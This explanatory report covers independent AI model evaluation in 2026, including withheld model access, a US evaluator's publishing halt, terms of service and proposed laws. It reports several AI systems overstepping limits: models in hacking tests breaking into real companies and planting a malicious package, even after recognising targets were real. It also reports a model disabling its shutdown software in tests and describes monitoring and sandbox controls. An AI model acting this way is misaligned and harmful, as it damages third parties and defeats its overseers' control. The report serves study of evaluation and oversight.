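Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. ITPro reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given the model to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The model has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company as saying the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" while Anthropic worked with the US government to widen access.

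A possible explanation emerged three weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so either American officials had finished testing Astra by then or they applied the policy less consistently than the official claimed.

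The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report of 11 October that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed this the next day but would not promise that it would last. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had reason to be cautious. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the export order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. Developers may therefore withdraw from a foreign evaluator because their own government wants them to.

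The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. In January, a member of Parliament had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on this, for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). When UK AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether the developer withheld it, the tests are unfinished or the results are secret.

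De Zoete argued that the institute still tests a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". That is a fair defence of its ability to warn ministers, since its work on Astra shows roughly what the best models can do. That work is less useful to a hospital or bank that wants to use Mythos 5.1, because safeguards and behaviour differ between developers' models.

### Anthropic's suspension of cyber tests

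On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of them.

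The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It kept going after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

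Anthropic had a good reason to pause cyber evaluations, since each further run risked another break-in. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that outside testers had resumed their cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It didn't say when they had restarted, so the pause may have lasted up to 39 days. Reuters reported that it lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic used that phrase only about a pause in some of its training. Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations stopped only briefly.

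Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the day after this announcement. Outside testers therefore probably had less time than usual to evaluate the model's hacking abilities, unless Anthropic had delayed the release to make up for the pause.

The tests resumed on new terms. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept several practices:

- Tests run in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and the evaluator checks the seal before each evaluation.
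- Before starting, the evaluator has the model try to escape under close supervision and confirms that the task can be solved, because models faced with an impossible task look for other routes.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are off limits.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

An evaluator that needs internet access has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably stop a model that acts without authorisation. UK AISI had reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so this condition applies to tests the institute runs.

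These precautions are sensible, but an evaluator that must state the limits in every prompt will learn less about what a model does when a user forgets to state them. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercise, Astra almost entirely stopped attacking outside targets once the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. One solution would be to let evaluators leave the limits out of prompts in simulations that have no connection to real systems.

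### What an evaluator can do without consent

Anyone can test an open-weight model on their own computers because its developer has published the weights. In April 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The centre combined several benchmark results into a single measure of capability, compared the model with the best public American and Chinese models over time, and found that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

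The centre had earlier tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. NIST reported that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. It was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

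In some ways, open weights give an evaluator more freedom than an agreement does. The developer can't shorten the test, swap the version or take the model back. The evaluator can read the model's full reasoning, retrain it to remove its refusals and repeat the test a year later. But criminals can do the same things. A developer also can't recall weights people have already downloaded, so the results come too late to prevent a dangerous release. And the most capable American models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights.

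An evaluator can still buy access to a closed model once it is on sale, and the price needn't be an obstacle. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A dozen such runs would cost about $2,000. But UK AISI ran the test with the model's safeguards disabled. If a university ran it on the public version and the model failed, nobody could tell whether the model lacked the skill or its safeguards had blocked it. Evaluators can't buy access at all to a model like Mythos 5.1, which is available only to approved partners.

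| | Access with consent | Open-weight model | Product on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before or after release | After release | After release |
| Safeguards | The developer may reduce or remove them | The evaluator can remove them | On, unless the evaluator finds a way past them |
| Internal reasoning | Sometimes, by agreement | Complete | Usually a summary or nothing |
| Company information | Sometimes, by agreement | Only what the company publishes | Only what the company publishes |

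If the developer of a closed model withdraws, evaluators can still test how well the product refuses dangerous requests and whether hostile instructions on a web page can hijack it. They can't establish whether a model is safe in time for it to be changed before release, or how much damage it could do without its safeguards. A jailbreak can show some of what the model could do without them, but only if it succeeds.

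They also can't examine models that a company uses only internally, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test at the time. And they can't judge whether the company's own monitoring would catch such an attack. Customers can't buy the source code, training data, monitoring systems or conversations with engineers that, ITPro reported, OpenAI offers under its agreements with outside assessors.

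### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

Testing a commercially available model can also violate the developer's terms of service. These commonly forbid customers to bypass the model's safeguards, which evaluators must attempt in order to test whether the safeguards work. The developer can respond by closing the evaluator's account. In the United States, researchers also worry about lawsuits under the federal anti-hacking statute and the copyright rules against circumventing technical protections.

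*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that these risks discourage honest research and proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts, for example by letting a trusted body such as a university approve researchers in advance, or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal.

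A criminal can claim to be a researcher. This is a weak objection to the legal promise, because a company could still sue anyone who misused what they found. It is a stronger objection to protecting accounts, because a company watching someone extract instructions for a weapon may have only minutes to decide whether to cut them off. Approval in advance deals with this better than an appeal afterwards, but it restores some of the dependence on permission that the proposal is meant to remove.

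Developers and governments have only partly adopted the idea of a safe harbour for evaluators. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against evaluators who keep to the Code's conditions. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of research from the circumvention rules, mainly because it thought the obstacles had other causes, such as companies' control over accounts. Even a complete safe harbour would give evaluators access only to the product as sold, so it can't replace the models without safeguards that developers lend under an agreement.

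### How old results lose value

After a developer withdraws, its earlier results remain, but each applies to one version of a model used with one set of tools. Such results can go out of date quickly. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

Suppose Zero Energy had been ready in June, and OpenAI had stopped cooperating after UK AISI used it to test Sol. The result would have described OpenAI's newest model for 69 days. After that, an official who relied on it would have wrongly thought that OpenAI's best model couldn't break into a hardened network. Results can be late even when the developer cooperates. UK AISI published Astra's Zero Energy result on 1 December, 89 days after the model's release.

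A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. UK AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve its performance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that its findings on the two Astra models "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". Evidence that a model can do something dangerous therefore stays useful longer than evidence that it can't, because the model's successors will probably be at least as capable. But defenders also improve, and the computers in Zero Energy lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so an attack that worked there might fail on an up-to-date network.

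Results about a model's conduct are harder to apply to a later model. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outside software without being asked far more often than Sol, but in one of Apollo Research's scenarios it falsified data far less often. Nobody could have predicted from Sol's results alone whether Astra would behave better or worse.

### Duties after leaving and terms for leaving

A few duties probably survive a developer's exit. Companies usually write confidentiality clauses to outlast the agreement, so an evaluator would still have to keep the developer's secrets. The developer still couldn't advertise that it took part, and laws such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act would apply to it as before. But the public AI pledges contain no duties comparable to those Privacy Shield placed on former members.

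Developers and evaluators could add exit terms to their agreements without any new law. The simplest is a notice period, which must be longer than the usual gap between releases to be useful. If OpenAI had given 30 days' notice the day after it announced GPT-5.6, its obligations would have ended by late July, well before it released Astra. A 90-day notice period would have lasted until 25 September and covered that release.

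The agreement could also require a developer to publish a statement whenever it leaves or withholds a model from evaluation. The statement would name the model and give a general reason, including whether a government had asked the developer to withhold it. Anthropic could then have explained in a sentence why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. The evaluator should also be free to announce that it had no access, because a developer that wants to leave quietly has little reason to publish anything.

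Without a rule about tests already under way, a developer could withdraw as soon as it learned that early results were bad. The agreement could require the developer to keep the tested version available until the evaluator had finished, and let the evaluator publish the results on the terms that applied when the work began.

Emergency suspensions need different treatment, because a developer should not have to give 90 days' notice before stopping a test in which a model is attacking real companies. Anthropic announced its suspension after seven days, during which it traced the break-ins and began contacting the organisations affected. An agreement could allow an immediate halt if the developer disclosed it within, say, ten days, listed the tests affected and gave evaluators the lost time back before releasing the model.

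Some developers might refuse to sign an agreement that was harder to leave, and an evaluator with no other source of unreleased models might prefer weak terms to none. But stricter exit terms would be little burden to a company that intends to stay, so a refusal would be evidence about the developer's intentions. A court might not enforce these terms if the agreement is only a memorandum of understanding, but publishing them would still make a breach easier to prove.

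## What is left when the evaluator stops testing or publishing?

An evaluator can stop publishing even when developers keep cooperating. In 2026 the US centre lost two directors and, according to press reports, the White House ordered it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. It continued testing them, so companies and some officials still learned from its work, but the public learned much less.

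### The US centre in 2026

The White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after he had led the centre for four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The explanation is plausible but comes mostly from unnamed officials.

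Burns' successor, Chris Fall, announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The Commerce Department removed the details from its website later that month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Hindustan Times cited unnamed people who said that White House officials had told the centre to take the announcement down.

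In early June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the same unnamed people were reported as saying that officials had told the centre to stop publishing. They said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials responsible, and that the halt would last while the government put the order into effect. Officials finished the framework required by the order on 3 August, but the halt was still in place in November. In its reply to the June report, the White House praised Cairncross and did not deny the instruction.

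The centre did publish two assessments in July, both of Chinese models. The summary of the first, CAISI (2026), says that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. Six days later the centre and UK AISI released a preliminary report, CAISI (2026), which placed the hacking abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 well behind those of the best American models.

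These exceptions suggest that the halt mainly protects information about American models. But the centre had published little about those models before June, and its last full public report on one appears to be the December 2024 joint test of OpenAI's o1. The public may therefore have lost fewer reports than "halt" implies, though it may also have lost the prospect of new ones.

Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. In September 2025, according to NIST, the centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August 2026 about reports that the centre no longer published such findings. Khanna (2026) pointed out that Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to publish them "as appropriate".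 He also asked the secretary to justify the changes of leadership, the missing agreements and the blocked assessments. Fall had resigned in July after three months, leaving the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, as acting head.

The centre got its present name after Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". He also created a Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate federal policy and reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 12 October CNA relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

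AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published on 8 November, gives a milder account. Two former officials, also unnamed, told AP that the White House arrangement was informal. Both reports describe control moving towards the White House, but they leave it unclear whether anyone had formally changed jobs.

In late November, NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news. The six tasks the page gives the centre include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, but not publishing the results.

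The centre was also short of money throughout the year. Transformer puts its funding at $15 million, by adding half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund to its $10 million annual budget. Transformer also says that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

### The case for secrecy

The administration has not publicly explained the halt, but there is a reasonable case for secrecy. A report that describes how testers got past a model's safeguards can help criminals do the same. If a report shows that one model is much better than others at breaking into networks, hostile governments learn which model to steal. These risks grow as models become better at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) also has information about foreign attackers that it can't put in a public report, and a test designed around that information might reveal it.

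Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of this in a letter to the White House on 26 June. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's involvement and warned about adversaries stealing American technology. But he asked officials to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

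Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Other critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but if the evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders have no original report to compare with what officials say.

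Some people think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money, if it were brought closer to the president. More surprisingly, the developer OpenAI lobbied to strengthen the office that tests its models. It may value the centre's expertise, and may also prefer a civilian tester to security officials, who could be quicker to delay a launch.

Security is a strong reason to withhold working attack code, secret test questions and flaws that a developer has not yet fixed. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that the centre tested a model. It also doesn't justify withholding every hacking score. The Kimi K3 report gave the average performance of the strongest American models with their safeguards switched off, so officials evidently considered those averages safe to release in July.

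### What silence takes away

An evaluation can change what outsiders believe about a developer, help the developer fix faults, inform officials and leave evidence for law enforcement. The table compares an evaluator that only stops publishing with one that also stops testing.

| Use of the evaluation | Publishing stops | Testing stops too |
|---|---|---|
| Changing outsiders' beliefs | Lost, unless the developer reveals the result | Lost |
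| Helping the developer | Continues | Lost, unless another tester finds the fault |
| Informing officials | Continues for those who receive the results | Officials depend on developers and other testers |
| Leaving evidence | Records exist, but investigators must know to ask for them | Only old records remain |

The centre still tests models but has stopped publishing its findings. Developers can fix the problems it finds, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent before anyone had published anything about them. But a developer that ignores a finding no longer has to worry that customers will read about it.

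Officials can also receive a result and ignore it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Claude Fable 5 only days before the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to it, and that Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Yet the centre played only a minor part in the decision, which White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to shape. If the centre had published its assessment, outsiders could at least have compared the order with the evidence.

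When the centre stops publishing, researchers lose its methods as well as its scores. The GLM-5.2 assessment has appendices explaining how the centre compared American and Chinese models, so another laboratory can criticise or copy the approach. Nobody outside government can do this with a private briefing.

Some foreign governments lose more than others. The US centre and UK AISI have a memorandum on sharing research and tests, and their joint work on Kimi K3 shows that they kept cooperating after June. A government without such an arrangement has to rely on what companies and other evaluators publish. Congress funds the centre but is not much better informed. In October, two Democratic senators were still writing letters to find out how far the industry had influenced the secret testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

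### A duty that ended and agreements that survived

The federal government had already abandoned one source of information about AI tests, the reports required by Executive Order 14110. The order, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers training the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their own safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to report only to officials, and the order did not require them to let outsiders test their models.

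Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the duty ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules four months earlier but had not finished them.

The testing agreements of August 2024 survived, in the renegotiated form that NIST announced in May 2026, and so did the centre.

In this case, the voluntary arrangement lasted longer than the binding one. A president could end the reporting duty with a signature, and the companies subject to it had little reason to defend it. Neither side had much to gain from ending the voluntary agreements, which gave developers free expert testing and a good relationship with officials, and let the government learn about models it could not otherwise see.

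But the agreements have always covered only companies willing to sign, whereas the order applied to every developer above its threshold, including those that would have preferred to tell the government nothing. The terms of the agreements are also secret, so the renegotiated versions may be stronger or weaker than those the companies signed in 2024.

Voluntary agreements do not generally outlast legal duties. Executive Order 14110 bound developers, but the next president was free to revoke it. An act of Congress would have been harder to remove, and California's SB 53 was still in force nearly a year after Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The US centre has the same weakness as the revoked order, because no statute specific to it requires it to exist or to publish.

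### Who could fill the gap?

UK AISI is the closest substitute. It has more money than the US centre, tests many of the same models and still publishes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* (2026) that in July the institute released its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, and found that the gap had shrunk that year. But the institute depends on American companies for most of its models, and the White House showed in September that it could interrupt the supply. UK AISI also can't make American agencies act on a warning. It is part of a government department, so British ministers could silence it in much the same way.

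Governments also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which the US centre founded in November 2024. Its ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes testing practices that the members have agreed on. Shared practices make it easier to compare a Japanese result with a British one. But they don't give either country access to an unreleased American model, and agreeing on how to test does not mean the members will publish a joint verdict on a particular product.

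Non-profits and other private groups can publish without a government's permission, and some can work without the developer's help. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, tested a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through its public interface and accepted no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly instructed the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

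This result is useful, and DeepSeek did not control it. But a group with only public access can't test a closed model before release, and private evaluators normally lack the secret intelligence that a government can use to design weapons-related tests. Groups that do get early access, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on the developer to renew it.

Some of the US centre's work also reaches the public through partners. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to developers, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale developed it with the centre and tried it on about 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. The government can therefore still contribute to public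 research, but DualChem is no substitute for an independent public report, because Scale has commercial ties to the industry, including to Meta, which bought 49% of the company in 2025.

Free software can preserve part of an evaluator's skill. Inspect, which UK AISI released in 2024, lets anyone run the same tests on different models and record the results in a standard form. If a government unit closed, a university could repeat its published tests but not its secret ones, which are often the most informative. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models learn from widely distributed tests, so a good test needs questions that no model has seen. People would still have to keep writing those questions, because Inspect doesn't produce them.

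Finally, developers could report the centre's findings in their system cards. But Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by the US centre. The centre may have found nothing worth listing, or the companies may have been unable or unwilling to report what it found. Readers can't tell which. Even a fuller account from a developer would lack an outsider's independence.

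### Making an evaluator harder to silence

The most direct remedy is to write the centre into law. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 18 June. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. A week after the bill was introduced, the House science committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee also added the task of tracking how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves.

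If a statute established the centre, a president could not lawfully abolish it without Congress. But the heads of offices inside a department can usually be replaced at will, so a statute might not have kept Burns in his job. It also would not prevent another instruction to stop publishing unless it specifically required publication.

Money is a second problem. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the current appropriation. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that limits how much bills can authorise. Kratsios, who would oversee some of the centre's senior staff under the October plan, has also said the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

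Even a $100 million authorisation would not secure the centre's funding, because it only permits spending and Congress still has to appropriate the money. A later Congress could keep the centre in law but give it almost nothing. Multi-year appropriations would protect it better, because an evaluator could then hire specialists knowing it had money to pay them beyond the current year.

Requiring the evaluator to publish would address the halt itself. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release, according to a translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is enough for an early warning but not for thorough tests. The US centre finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 after 22 days, and even its preliminary report on Kimi K3 took seven. The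 proposal also doesn't cover American models.

A broader law could require the centre to name each model it tests within, say, 30 days of release, and to publish an unclassified summary of the results. Dangerous details could go to congressional committees in a classified annex, and the centre could delay publishing a finding while the developer fixed the flaw. Five Democratic senators suggested a similar format on 3 August, when they asked the administration to explain its restrictions on access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes them as saying that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

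The main risk of requiring an evaluator to publish bad results is that developers would stop lending it models. Congress could reduce that risk by making federal purchases conditional on testing, or remove it by making testing compulsory. Without either measure, the evaluator might publish more reports but test fewer models.

Having several evaluators is another protection, because an order to stop one would leave the others working. In a letter of 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to expand testing at both the centre and the Energy Department's national laboratories, and to supplement both with qualified outsiders (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). The outsiders matter most, because the laboratories answer to the same president as the centre.

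Obernolte's bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed placing it in the Energy, State or War Department, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. A move to a security department might give the centre more influence and better computers, but would probably make it publish less.

Obernolte's larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Transformer wrote in July that the draft was very unlikely to pass in this Congress because of a dispute over its plan to override state AI laws. The smaller bill on the centre has wider support, but it too will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
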